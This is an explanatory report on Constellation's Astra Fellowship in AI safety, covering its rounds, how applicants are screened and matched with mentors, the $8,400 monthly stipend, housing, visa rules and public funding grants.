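# The Astra Fellowship at Constellation: how fellows are chosen, what they are paid and who funds it

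## What is the Astra Fellowship, and how has it changed since 2024?

The Astra Fellowship is a full-time research programme in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, California, runs it. Fellows spend several months on research, and most work under a mentor. Mentors are senior researchers, usually from outside organisations such as think tanks, grantmakers or other AI safety non-profits. Constellation wants fellows to go on to full-time jobs in AI safety or start their own organisations. It does not require earlier experience in the field. It has scheduled three rounds so far, beginning in January 2024, January 2026 and September 2026.

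Constellation says its purpose is to make sure that people develop, deploy and govern "transformative AI" safely, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. It wants to prevent a permanent loss of human control to AI systems, mass deaths or human extinction, and authoritarian regimes that nobody can dislodge. Its staff find and place people in AI safety jobs, help founders start organisations, help existing organisations grow, and host events. Much of this happens in the Berkeley centre, a shared office for researchers from many employers. Besides Astra, Constellation offers a Visiting Fellowship for people who already work full-time in the field, a three-month Generator Residency for generalists, and an incubator for new organisations.

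### Constellation's start at Redwood Research

Constellation began inside Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The foundation Good Ventures still called it "a project of Redwood Research" in a May 2023 grant notice, *Constellation*, and said that staff from roughly 20 organisations used the office.

Constellation separated from Redwood in 2023. According to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a profile in a database of US non-profits, a new organisation of that name formed that year, and Redwood granted it the Constellation programme and its assets. Cause IQ also classes the new organisation as a "subordinate organization" of Redwood, without giving a reason. However, Constellation calls itself independent, and Open Philanthropy, the philanthropic funder that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, called it an independent research centre in a later grant notice. Cause IQ's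 figures come from the tax return for 2023, the year of the handover, so its label may describe only the starting arrangement.

Constellation's legal name is now Constellation Institute, Inc. The donation page *Constellation Institute, Inc* lists the same federal tax number as Cause IQ's profile, so both names belong to one legal entity. Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, another non-profit profile, uses both names and dates the tax exemption to January 2024, when the first Astra fellows were due to arrive. Constellation has not published the date it changed its name. Cause IQ had the old name in early 2025, and Constellation was using the new one on its website by spring 2026, but such databases lag behind events, so the change could have come somewhat earlier.

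### A fellow's week

Constellation publishes no timetable for an ordinary week, but its calls for applications to the third round give the main points. Fellows work full-time. Constellation promised them one meeting a week with their mentor and another with a research manager in both *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* and *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. A stream is a track with its own mentors, subject matter and call for applications.

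A research manager is a Constellation staff member who looks after the fellow and the project's progress, while the mentor supplies expertise in the subject. Constellation described the work as a mix of people management, project management, coaching and performance management in its summer 2025 job advert, *Research Program Manager*. The manager is supposed to quickly find out what is holding a project up and deal with it, and later to help place the fellow in a suitable job. Constellation added that some managers might work closely enough on the research to deserve authorship on papers, and said it had seen limited evidence of this in its work with Anthropic's fellows.

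Fellows spend the rest of the week on research and whichever of the centre's activities they choose to join. Constellation's main programme page, *Astra Fellowship*, advertises shared daily meals, weekly seminars, workshops, conferences and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a hypothetical crisis. Constellation reports more than 300 visitors a week. Fellows can also talk to the research managers in small groups, at office hours or over Slack. Most fellows work in Berkeley. For the third round, Constellation offered those already in the UK the option of working from the London Initiative for Safe AI, and it considers remote work in rare cases.

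What fellows do with their research hours depends on the stream. Those in the empirical stream run machine learning experiments on one of several problems:

- alignment, or getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend;
- control, which means limiting the damage a model could do if alignment failed;
- model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves;
- scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people find hard to check.

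At the start, the host organisation pitches projects to the fellows, and each fellow chooses one with their mentor. Earlier fellows worked on capabilities elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities) and produced an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Fellows in the strategy and governance stream study AI policy, institutions and long-run planning, and mostly work on questions their mentor already considers important. Constellation planned to accept a small number of fellows without a mentor, who would pursue their own topic with support from its staff. It said it had a high bar for these places. The topics it wanted these fellows to pursue included preventing extreme concentrations of power and finding ways to put AI strategy into practice inside governments and AI companies.

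Supervision was looser in 2024. Constellation told applicants to the first round that advisors, as it then called mentors, would each choose when and how to interact with their fellows, though most would often be in the office. For the second round, the listing *Astra Fellowship* on the Effective Altruism website advertised both weekly mentorship and research management.

### The three rounds

| Round | Dates | Length | Planned size | Tracks |
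|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 January to 1 April 2024 | 12 weeks | About 20 fellows | No separate streams |
| Second | 5 January to 31 March 2026, with a possible extension to the end of June | 12 weeks, or nearly 6 months with the extension | Not published | No separate streams; technical, security, governance, policy, strategy and field-building work |
| Third | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | About 5 months | Not published | Empirical; strategy and governance |

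Constellation announced the first Astra round and the Visiting Researcher Program together in autumn 2023. The Visiting Researcher Program offered about 20 people funding to continue their existing research in Constellation's office, while Astra fellows were to work with an advisor. Readers of the announcement asked how Astra differed from MATS, an established programme that also pairs newcomers with AI safety mentors and was expecting 50 to 60 people that winter. One person replied that the main differences were the advisors and the location. Another noted that four researchers were mentoring in both programmes, and recommended Astra to people mainly interested in AI governance because its advisors included Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, while MATS had no governance mentors that round.

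*AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how advanced AI might develop, is the best-known work to come out of Astra. It grew from a scenario that Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, first-round fellows in Kokotajlo's group, began writing with him during the programme. Lifland and Dean later co-founded the AI Futures Project.

The second round started twenty-one months after the first ended. For part of that time Constellation treated Astra as finished. An older version of its programmes page lists Astra under "Past programs" and describes it as a three-month project, and the job advert from summer 2025 refers to "previously our Astra research fellowship". Between the rounds, Constellation hosted Visiting Fellows, paid experienced people to pursue their own work in a year-long residency, and supported outside programmes including MATS.

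Constellation has never published a reason for the gap. In the job advert, it argued that AI safety had more good project ideas, willing researchers and available experts than it could use, and lacked the infrastructure to bring them together. Constellation was hiring programme managers to build that infrastructure. This would be consistent with a shortage of people to run a second round, but also with a simple preference for the other programmes. Constellation did not connect the advert to Astra's absence.

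Applications for the second round opened within weeks of that advert, on 28 August 2025, and closed on 26 September. Constellation called it "the second Astra Fellowship" in a notice that the University of Southern California passed on to its doctoral students (USC Viterbi, *Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity*, 2025), so no smaller round can have taken place unnoticed in between. According to Constellation's timetable, it sent acceptances on 6 November for a start on 5 January 2026, and the extension ran to "Jun 31", presumably the end of June. It is unknown how many fellows stayed on, but at least one probably did, since Constellation was still calling Joe Kwon a current fellow in April 2026, after the main programme had ended.

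For the third round, Constellation replaced the short programme and optional extension with a single five-month term and split the fellowship into two streams. Astra already included governance research in 2024, as the choice of advisors shows, but without a separate call for applications. Constellation's staff said they added the new stream because organisations in their building were telling them that employers wanted people who could think strategically and act on their own initiative, and that even graduates of established AI safety programmes often fell short of what a full-time job required. The staff hoped to train strategists who could get their ideas carried out, and "implementers who understand the strategy behind their actions".

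The mentor list has grown, and Constellation now names 34 mentors for strategy and governance and 11 for empirical research. Three of them are former fellows: Lifland, Dean and Aryan Bhatt, who leads a team at Redwood Research. The number of mentors is a poor guide to the size of the cohort because one mentor may take several fellows, another may take none, and independent fellows have no mentor. Constellation has not published a headcount for any round. The figure of about 20 for the first round is a plan from before applications closed. Constellation reports that over 80% of that cohort now work in AI safety, but does not say how many people that is.

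Some published dates for the fellowship appear beside details of the wrong round. In November 2026, Constellation's main programme page still showed the second round's timetable, from the opening of applications on 28 August to the extension in June, alongside the third round's streams, mentors and five-month length. Granted AI, a grant search service, copied the page in spring 2026 and listed a programme start of 14 September 2026 with "Acceptances sent November 6", a date from 2025. Constellation has not published when it sent decisions for the third round.

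There is little news of a fourth round. The programme page has a form for people who want to hear when the next cohort opens, but its remark that this could be "as soon as Summer 2026" dates from before the third round. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory last updated on 4 November, also lists an interest form and no open call.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

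Constellation's research managers support Astra, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. Anthropic and OpenAI set up the latter two for outside researchers. Applicants can easily confuse the three programs because their fellows can all work in the Berkeley office and the same people handle some of the paperwork.

Anthropic calls Constellation its "official recruiting partner". Constellation manages applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace, but the mentors are Anthropic researchers and the projects follow Anthropic's priorities. Fellows spend four months on an empirical project and aim for a public result such as a paper. Several cohorts start each year. The programme has also expanded beyond safety. In an April 2026 version of the posting, Anthropic offered places in security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine learning systems, and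 economics and societal impacts.

The OpenAI fellowship is newer, and its dates are closer to Astra's. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 6 April as a pilot, with the same application deadline as Astra's third round, 3 May, and the same start and end dates. Applicants send questions to an address at Constellation. OpenAI provides the mentors and lets fellows choose between a desk at Constellation and remote work. OpenAI expects fellows to produce substantial research by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It gives them credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems.

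Astra draws its mentors from many organisations and has room for policy and strategy work that involves no experiments. Its third-round calls do not require the kind of output that OpenAI asks for. Three of the 11 empirical mentors on Astra's page, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, are marked with a star, which Constellation says means they take part through their own company's fellowship. Anyone hoping to work with one of them should therefore probably apply to that company's programme. The route was more direct in 2024, when Henry Sleight, now on Constellation's staff, was an Astra fellow under Ethan Perez. Anthropic now lists Perez among the potential mentors for its own programme.

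## How are applicants screened, chosen and matched with mentors?

Constellation selects fellows differently for its two streams. In the third round, applicants to the empirical stream went through an application screen, a coding test with a referral check, work tests (sample tasks that resemble the job) and an interview. The strategy and governance stream had no coding test. After the first screen, mentors set their own tasks or asked for writing samples, staff checked referrals, and an interview followed.

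Constellation has not explained how it weighs these stages. A fellow's account of applying to the second round gives some more detail. MATS, which recruits from much the same pool, has analysed its own selection data, and the results suggest what such tests can and cannot predict.

### The application and its calendar

Both streams required a résumé and at least two references. Constellation "highly recommended" that strategy applicants add links to their writing, but made this optional for empirical applicants. Its staff said the strategy form took about 30 minutes. The listings site andpurpose.world advised applicants to allow one to two hours for the general part of the second-round form and another hour for each workstream they chose.

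| Round | Applications opened | Deadline | Decisions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Autumn 2023 | 10 November 2023, later 17 November | Not published | 8 January 2024 |
| Second | 28 August 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 5 January 2026 |
| Third | About 13 April 2026 | 3 May 2026 | Not published | 14 September 2026 |

The gap between the application deadline and the start of the fellowship has grown from about seven weeks in the first round to 14 in the second and 19 in the third, which leaves more time for tests and visas. In the second round, Constellation reviewed applications as they arrived and encouraged people to apply early. Another andpurpose.world listing gives 26 September as an early deadline and 17 October as the final one. Constellation's timetable has only the September date, so the October date was either a late extension or a mistake.

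Applicants to the third round waited at least a month for news. On 2 June 2026, one of them commented on Constellation's Effective Altruism Forum announcement to ask whether anyone had heard back "after the codesignal round". The applicant did not know whether replies were being sent in batches or whether silence meant rejection. In the second round, Constellation sent acceptances six weeks after the deadline. At that pace, third-round decisions would have come in mid-June, so the comment is not evidence of an unusual delay.

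*Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) is probably a relabelled notice of the third round, though it looks like an advertisement for a fourth. It was posted on 16 September, two days after the third round began. Its web address still has 2026 in it, and Constellation's own page has only an interest form for the next cohort.

### The empirical stream

Constellation wanted applicants for empirical research to have strong Python skills, basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, and the ability to learn quickly and change course as results came in. It also wanted "agency", by which it meant taking charge of a vaguely defined problem and solving it without being told how. Some mentors preferred applicants with advanced knowledge and good research taste, meaning the ability to pick questions worth working on.

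At the first stage, staff could judge applicants only by their applications. A résumé is decent evidence that someone can program or has published, but weak evidence of agency.

The coding test came next. The June comment suggests that Constellation used CodeSignal, a commercial platform for programming tests, as it had in the second round. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes a successful application to that round. Constellation let applicants reuse the CodeSignal score and references they had submitted to MATS. The test was unsupervised, but the rules banned AI help. Its tasks built on earlier answers, so it rewarded tidy code that was easy to change.

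MATS has found that this kind of test is a poor guide to research performance. According to its analysis *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, scores predicted admission fairly well in three successive cohorts, with an admitted applicant outscoring a rejected one roughly 70 to 78% of the time. Among admitted fellows, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings (correlations between −0.18 and +0.02). Each cohort had only 57 to 71 rated fellows, and selection had already removed most weak programmers. The test may therefore still be useful for rejecting people who cannot code, but it is much less useful for ranking those who can. The analysis recommended dropping it or giving it less weight.

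Constellation does not define the "referral check" that accompanies the test. Presumably staff contact the referees, who can describe how an applicant behaves over months of work, which no short test can show.

Work tests took up most of yeedrag's time. One was a five-hour research assessment in which applicants received a topic, came up with hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute presentation. Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute also asked for essays, for instance giving views on a research agenda or proposing new research questions. The essays took seven hours in all. For the third round, Constellation listed only "work tests", so it is unclear whether that round included the five-hour assessment.

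These tasks are closer to a fellow's work than a coding test is, and they may pick up something the written application misses. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared MATS's application scores with results on a five-hour engineering test designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Among 87 applicants, the correlation was only 0.05. All 87 had already passed several rounds of screening, which would shrink any correlation, and neither score had yet been checked against performance in the programme. A five-hour test is also too short to show whether someone can sustain a five-month project.

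The interview was the shortest stage. David Lindner of Google DeepMind interviewed yeedrag for 30 minutes, without having set a work test first. He began with a coding problem that needed general problem-solving rather than any particular algorithm. In the roughly seven minutes available, yeedrag explained a solution aloud but did not finish. Lindner then asked about a research proposal from the application, which yeedrag had not thought about for some time. Afterwards, yeedrag felt the interview had been a failure, but received an offer. An interviewer can follow up on weak answers and check that applicants understand what they submitted, but luck and nerves can strongly affect how an applicant does in half an hour.

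The Astra application took yeedrag 17.5 hours: three for the form, two for CodeSignal, twelve for work tests and the research assessment, and half an hour for the interview. Applicants who left the process earlier would have spent much less time.

### The strategy and governance stream

Constellation expected the best strategy applicants to have a deep understanding of catastrophic risks from AI, write and speak clearly, reason well about complicated questions and work without much direction. It preferred people who had set their own research agendas, or who had compared problems to decide which deserved attention, for example as grantmakers. It also valued a career in a related area such as policy, and an understanding of how AI companies, governments or investors behave.

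Its staff planned to choose from roughly three groups:

- AI safety professionals with several years of full-time work behind them, who want to take on a problem that few people have mapped out;
- junior people with less than about a year of full-time experience, whose strategic thinking shows in their research or in what former mentors say about them;
- mid-career professionals from fields such as policy, national security, law or the AI industry, who have already had meaningful exposure to AI safety.

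Mentors in this stream assessed applicants in different ways. One might set a task while another read an old blog post. This lets mentors look for what their own project needs, but it makes applicants hard to compare across mentors. Writing samples also favour people who have had the time and confidence to publish. They can show how well someone reasons, but not how long the piece took or how much help the writer had. Mentors have to rely on references and the interview to judge whether an applicant could get a policy adopted, which is part of what Constellation wanted from the stream.

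### Do applicants need earlier AI safety experience?

Constellation says on its main programme page that "Prior AI safety experience is not required" and that many of its most impactful fellows came from neighbouring fields. But when its staff announced the strategy and governance stream, they said applicants should have "prior engagement with AI safety".

The two statements are compatible if "experience" means a job or research project in the field and "engagement" includes courses, reading and short fellowships. A lawyer who had never worked in AI safety could satisfy both by having completed a research fellowship such as ERA or Pivotal, which the staff gave as examples. A lawyer who had only just discovered the subject would almost certainly not have enough engagement.

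Constellation also wrote the main page's description before it narrowed the programme to two streams. It used the same sentence to advertise the second round, when it was recruiting for five broad areas, including security engineering and building up the AI safety field. The sentence now fits the empirical stream better than the other, since a good machine learning engineer needs only basic knowledge of AI safety to meet the empirical stream's stated criteria, unless the mentor wants more.

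In practice, newcomers compete with people who have already done other programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) puts Astra at the top of a ladder of fellowships, beside MATS and the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes, although its author calls the placements "somewhat vibes based". The author also collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and counted Constellation's among the best because it explained what the organisation looks for and what successful applicants had done. Constellation has not published that letter, which would probably answer the question about experience better than either public statement.

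### Matching fellows with mentors

In the strategy and governance stream, much of the matching happens during selection, because mentors do some of the screening. Constellation has not published how many mentors an applicant can be considered for, or what happens when two mentors want the same person. A strong applicant whom no mentor picks would presumably not get in, unless Constellation offered them one of its few independent places.

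Those places are meant for the experienced professionals in the first of the three groups. These applicants would have no mentor, so there is no obvious reason for anyone outside Constellation to set them a task at the second stage. Constellation has not said who judges their applications. It suggested that people with full-time experience and a strong pitch could also try its Visiting Fellowship or its incubator.

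For the empirical stream, Constellation said it would pair fellows with mentors at the start of the programme, when host organisations pitch their projects. An applicant could therefore accept a place before knowing the project, and perhaps before knowing the mentor. At least one fellow in the second round, yeedrag, knew the mentor in advance, having received an offer from Scott Emmons, then listed as a Google DeepMind researcher, after the interview with Lindner. Even then, the project could be undecided when the programme began, as Opportunities for Youth's *Constellation Astra Fellowship 2026* describes two opening weeks in which mentors presented ideas and fellows scoped their projects.

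The offer from Emmons, and the tests that Redwood and the UK institute chose to send, suggest that mentors and their organisations strongly influence who is selected. Constellation has not said whether its staff can overrule them. The three starred mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI choose fellows through their own companies' programmes, which leaves eight mentors for empirical applicants to Astra.

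### Do network references favour insiders?

In both third-round calls, Constellation encouraged applicants to include a referee from its network "when possible". It did not define the network, though its 2025 advert promised fellows access to about 150 "network participants". Encouraging such referees appears to favour people who already know someone at the centre. Newcomers from neighbouring fields, whom Constellation says it wants, are the least likely to have such a contact.

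Constellation does not require a reference from someone in its network, but there is a reasonable case for encouraging one, since staff can interpret praise more accurately when they know the referee's standards. At least one applicant, yeedrag, got in with referees from elsewhere, who were a manager at an insurance company and a professor whose joint paper with yeedrag was not about AI safety. However, yeedrag had been to Constellation before, and it is unclear whether Constellation was already encouraging network references in that round.

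MATS has better data on a similar question. In its *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation made at least one mentor group's ranked list, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. People with such referees have usually done relevant work, which could explain the gap without favouritism.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that mentors gave fellows with a referee from the AI safety network an average of 7.65 out of 10, and other fellows 7.31. Once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores for the application, the referee's employer did not improve the prediction at all. The sample was one cohort of under 90 fellows, but if Astra's applicants are similar, giving extra credit for a referee's employer would disadvantage outsiders without producing better fellows. The analysis did not cover what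 referees wrote, which could still be worth reading.

### Are the mentors' views too narrow?

Readers of *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* (2023), the first-round announcement, complained that the advisors covered too little of the field. One thought most advisors worked on interpretability (finding out how models work internally) or evaluations, or shared the outlook of Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher. The readers said that agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose, was missing, and named John Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski as examples of people who work on it.

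The organisers replied that they might add a few advisors in the following weeks, that some had chosen not to appear on the website, and that they would like to hear which areas were missing. One critic conceded that few people do this kind of work and that those who do might not be available.

None of the three researchers is on the current mentor list. The strategy and governance side has become much broader, with mentors from think tanks, grantmakers and new organisations, although 13 of the 34 work at Coefficient Giving. Only eight empirical mentors are available through Astra, of whom five work at Redwood Research, two at Truthful AI and one at SecureBio. In the second round, Opportunities for Youth listed empirical mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An empirical applicant with little interest in Redwood's research now has few alternatives within Astra, though the Anthropic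 and OpenAI fellowships partly make up for this.

### How well does selection work?

Constellation has published no applicant numbers or acceptance rates for any round. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. Astra may be similarly hard to get into, but the evidence is indirect.

Constellation has not compared application scores with how fellows later performed, so we also don't know whether Astra picks the right people. MATS (2026) made this comparison for three cohorts and found that application data explained between 8 and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The ratings hardly changed from one cohort to the next, even as MATS altered its selection process. MATS concluded that the quality of the applicants mattered more than how they were chosen. If this also holds for Astra, many of the people it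 narrowly rejects would have done about as well as those it narrowly accepts.

Constellation's main evidence of success is that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. In August 2025, it wrote that these fellows had "transitioned to full-time roles", which would include anyone who had since left, but in 2026 it wrote that they were "now working" in such roles. If the cohort had the planned 20 or so members, that is about 17 people. Constellation has not explained how it collected the information or which jobs it counts, and it has published no equivalent figure for the second round.

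Even if the 80% figure is exactly right, it combines the effect of the programme with the effect of selection. Constellation chooses capable people who already want to work in AI safety, and some would have found jobs in the field anyway. The same figure could mean that Astra raised the share by about 10 percentage points, if 70% would have found such jobs without it, or by 60, if only 20% would have.

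A comparison group would help to separate the programme's effect from the ability of the people it selects. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including Astra, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published such a comparison. He proposed comparing the last people accepted with the first people rejected. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a difference in their careers 18 months later would mostly be due to the programme. Astra's cohorts are probably too small for this on their own, and Thomas-Walters suggested pooling data from several programmes. The method would also measure the benefit only for borderline applicants. Some readers objected that most of a programme's value may come from a few exceptional fellows. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to have entered the field without help.

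Individual careers give some reason to think Astra makes a difference. Michael Chen worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, during the first round and joined its policy team straight afterwards. He says Astra led directly to the job. Aryan Bhatt worked with a Redwood mentor and then took a job at Redwood. For both men the fellowship was a long trial with a future employer, and Constellation expects many fellows to join organisations that take part in Astra. But Constellation chose which testimonials to publish, and METR might otherwise have hired someone just as good.

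Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, argued that his programme exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, including some who would have got there eventually. Astra could be valuable for the same reason, but Constellation has not published how long its first fellows took to find their jobs.

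## What do fellows receive in pay, housing and visa support?

Third-round fellows in both streams receive a stipend of $8,400 a month. Constellation lists no housing benefit for them, although it covered housing in the first round. It supports one kind of visa for people coming from abroad and two kinds of work permission for foreign students at US universities.

### The stipend and the research money

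The stipend comes to $42,000 over five months. The third round is slightly shorter, so its total would be nearer $40,000 if Constellation pays by the day. The same rate over a full year would be about $100,000.

Constellation also offers empirical fellows a compute budget of up to $15,000 a month, or $75,000 over five months. This money pays for running AI models and experiments, and fellows do not receive it as income. A project with few experiments may need far less than the maximum.

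Constellation lists no compute budget for strategy and governance fellows, who instead get $2,000 to attend relevant workshops and conferences. For the second round, when Astra had no separate streams, the listings site Opportunity Desk (2025) advertised about $15,000 a month in compute for each fellow. A governance fellow who now wants to run experiments on AI models would presumably have to ask for compute funding.

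Fellows in both streams also get a workspace, shared daily meals and help with finding a job. In its third-round calls, Constellation promises "operational and financial support" to fellows who start an organisation, but its examples are services such as hiring and fundraising. It calls this help "advisory services" on its main page, so the support may not include a grant.

### Housing in each round

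In the first round, Constellation covered housing and travel and paid a stipend. It did not publish the amount, so readers cannot tell whether fellows are better off under the current terms. For the second round, it described the stipend only as "competitive".

Neither third-round call mentions housing, moving costs or travel to Berkeley. The main programme page, which still has the second round's timetable, lists no housing benefit either, so Constellation probably dropped the benefit in that round. It has not given a reason.

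Constellation still houses people in another programme. According to its *Visiting Fellowship*, visiting fellows get housing in Berkeley, travel to and from the programme, and lunch and dinner every weekday, but no stipend. They already work full-time in AI safety, and many presumably have a salary and a home elsewhere. Astra fellows are often between jobs or degrees and need an income. A larger stipend in place of housing suits people who already live nearby or are happy to share, but is less convenient for someone who has to find a five-month let from abroad.

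### What the stipend leaves after rent

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) publishes a "fair market rent" for each area. According to HUD's *Fair Market Rents for the Housing Choice Voucher Program* (2026), this is an estimate of the 40th percentile of what recent movers pay for a home of standard quality, including utilities, so about 40% of them pay less. The table uses the rents for Alameda County, which includes Berkeley, from the state housing department's *2026 California HOME rent limits*.

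| Home | Monthly rent | Share of stipend | Left before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a two-bedroom | $1,456 | 17% | $6,944 |
| Studio | $2,142 | 26% | $6,258 |
| One-bedroom | $2,385 | 28% | $6,015 |

HUD's new rates took effect on 1 October 2026, shortly after the third round began, so these figures are slightly out of date.

Rents in Berkeley itself are similar. Williams and Eberhart (2026) reported in *Market Medians*, a memo to the city's rent board, that median rents for new tenancies in 2025 were $1,895 for a studio and $2,280 for a one-bedroom. The one-bedroom median reached $2,650 in the last three months of the year, though this was based on few lettings. The board is checking some of the 2025 data for errors, according to the Berkeley Rent Board's *Data & Reports*.

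Some parts of the city cost more. The local housing authority, which subsidises rents for poorer tenants, bases its subsidies on one-bedroom rents of $2,508 to $2,799, depending on the ZIP code (Berkeley Housing Authority's *Payment Standards*). A fellow paying the highest of these rents would spend a third of the stipend on housing. Williams and Eberhart consider a household burdened by housing costs when it spends over 30% of its pre-tax income on rent. For an Astra fellow, that threshold would be $2,520 a month.

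A single person can therefore live in Berkeley on the stipend, but someone supporting a family would have much less money to spare. These figures are for ordinary tenancies, and a furnished five-month rental would probably cost more.

### How the pay compares with MATS

MATS pays a smaller stipend but provides housing, travel and meals. Its ten-week autumn 2026 programme, which overlapped with Astra's third round, offered $5,000 a month. An Astra fellow would receive $3,400 a month more, or about $1,000 more after renting a one-bedroom apartment at HUD's rate, before tax and travel.

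MATS has since raised its stipend to $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for 12 weeks, for the round that starts in January 2027, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. In its announcement, MATS gives this as $6,400 a month, counting a month as four weeks, but it is about $6,900 per calendar month. That is roughly $900 more than an Astra fellow would have left after renting a one-bedroom. An Astra fellow who split a two-bedroom would have about as much left as the MATS stipend.

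| Programme | Monthly stipend | Housing | Travel to the programme | Monthly compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, third round | $8,400 | Not listed | Not listed | Up to $15,000, empirical stream only |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | Provided | Provided | $8,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 for four weeks | Provided | Provided | Up to $16,000 for technical tracks, $8,000 for others |
| Constellation Visiting Fellowship | None | Provided | Provided | Not listed |

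How Astra's pay compares with MATS's depends on the housing MATS provides, since a room in a shared flat is worth less than a private flat. Astra also lasts longer, so its fellows earn more in total. An Astra fellow renting a one-bedroom flat would have about $30,000 left after five months' rent. But MATS fellows can apply to stay for another six or 12 months with a stipend, housing and compute, and MATS says it has recently accepted about 80% of those who apply. Constellation offered an extension in the second round but has not advertised one for the third.

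### Which visas does Constellation support?

Constellation supports the J-1 visa and accepts F-1 students who have permission to work through curricular practical training (CPT) or optional practical training (OPT). It requires approval from a designated school official (DSO), the person at a US university who keeps foreign students' immigration records and authorises or recommends their off-campus work.

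Fellows who live outside the United States would most likely use the J-1, a visa for exchange visitors, including researchers and trainees. An organisation approved by the US State Department has to sponsor each visitor. Constellation has not said who pays the visa fees or who sponsors Astra fellows, though the sponsor could be Constellation itself or an outside organisation acting on its behalf.

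**F-1** is the usual status for foreign students at US universities. These students need permission to work off campus, and CPT and OPT are two ways to get it.

**CPT** covers work that forms part of a degree course, so students have to use it before they graduate. Constellation accepts only full-time CPT, and Astra's third round runs through the autumn term, so a student would need the university to authorise full-time work during that term. According to SMU's *USCIS Announces Fee Increases and Changes in Premium Processing*, students who do more than 12 months of full-time CPT lose their right to OPT. Five months at Astra would not exceed that limit on its own.

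**OPT** is temporary work directly related to the student's main subject, for up to 12 months before or after graduation (USCIS, 2022). The DSO must recommend it, and the student then applies to USCIS, the immigration agency, for permission to work (ICE's *Optional Practical Training*). A computer scientist in the empirical stream can easily show the link to their degree, but a physicist who wants to study AI policy may find it harder to persuade the DSO.

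Timing can be a problem for applicants who need OPT. SMU told its students that USCIS could take up to 90 days to decide on an application. If Constellation kept to the second round's pace, it would have sent third-round decisions in mid-June, and an applicant who waited for an offer before filing might not have had permission to work by September. Graduates can file earlier because they do not need a job offer to apply for OPT.

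Filing early also carries a risk, because USCIS allows a total of only 90 days of unemployment during the first 12 months of OPT after graduation, according to its *Optional Practical Training Extension for STEM Students* (2026). Someone whose OPT began before mid-June and who had no other qualifying work over the summer would have passed that limit by the time the third round started.

### Who may not be covered?

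Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can extend OPT by 24 months if their employers meet extra conditions. These include enrolling in E-Verify, a federal system for checking that staff may work in the country, and agreeing a formal training plan. Constellation says that it supports "OPT", but not whether it meets these conditions. Anyone already on the extension may want to ask before applying.

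Constellation lists no other visas. This could affect some of the mid-career professionals it wants for the strategy and governance stream. Some foreigners in such jobs hold an H-1B, which allows them to work only for the employer that sponsored them, so they would probably need to change status or find another arrangement to join Astra full-time.

Constellation promises international applicants "support and guidance", but this does not guarantee that every successful applicant will be able to come, because a university can refuse to approve the work or the US government can refuse a visa.

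### The London hub and remote work

Working from the London Initiative for Safe AI seems to be an option only for people who can already live and work in Britain, because the visa terms cover only the United States. Constellation has not said whether London fellows receive the same stipend or get meals.

MATS offers no visa support for its London office, but says it can probably place people there if they have trouble getting a visa for Berkeley. Constellation has made no similar offer to Astra fellows.

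Constellation allows remote work only in rare cases and has not published its criteria, so people who cannot get a US visa and do not live in the UK should ask about it before putting many hours into an application. A remote fellow would miss the shared meals and chance conversations in the Berkeley office.

### Employment status, tax and health insurance

Constellation has not stated publicly whether fellows are employees, independent contractors or grant recipients. Their status affects how much of the $8,400 they keep and can affect which visas they are eligible for. According to STScI's *Host Institution Employment Policy FAQ*, which covers NASA's Hubble fellowships, fellows on a stipend do not pay social security taxes but may lose benefits such as unemployment insurance.

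Constellation has not explained how fellows should treat the stipend for tax purposes. MATS tells its fellows to treat their stipends as private grants, on which they may owe tax depending on where they reside. Astra's stipend may work the same way, but fellows would need to ask to be sure.

The published benefits also do not include health insurance, which federal rules require J-1 visitors to have. If Constellation does not provide it, fellows who are not covered through a university, a partner or a parent will have to pay for it out of their stipend.

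## Who pays for the fellowship, and what do public records show?

The only public grant that mentions Astra came through Open Philanthropy and supported fellows in the first round. No public record shows who paid for the second and third rounds. The most likely source is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which had already backed Constellation with more than $20 million.

### The public grants

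| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation, then part of Redwood Research | June 2023 | $3,000,000 | Office space in Berkeley |
| AI Safety Support | By July 2024 | $617,000 | Individuals taking part in Astra |
| Constellation | April 2024 | $3,200,000 | General support |
| Constellation | June 2024 | $16,750,000, in two grants | Programmes and operating expenses, including research, workshops, residencies and fellowships |

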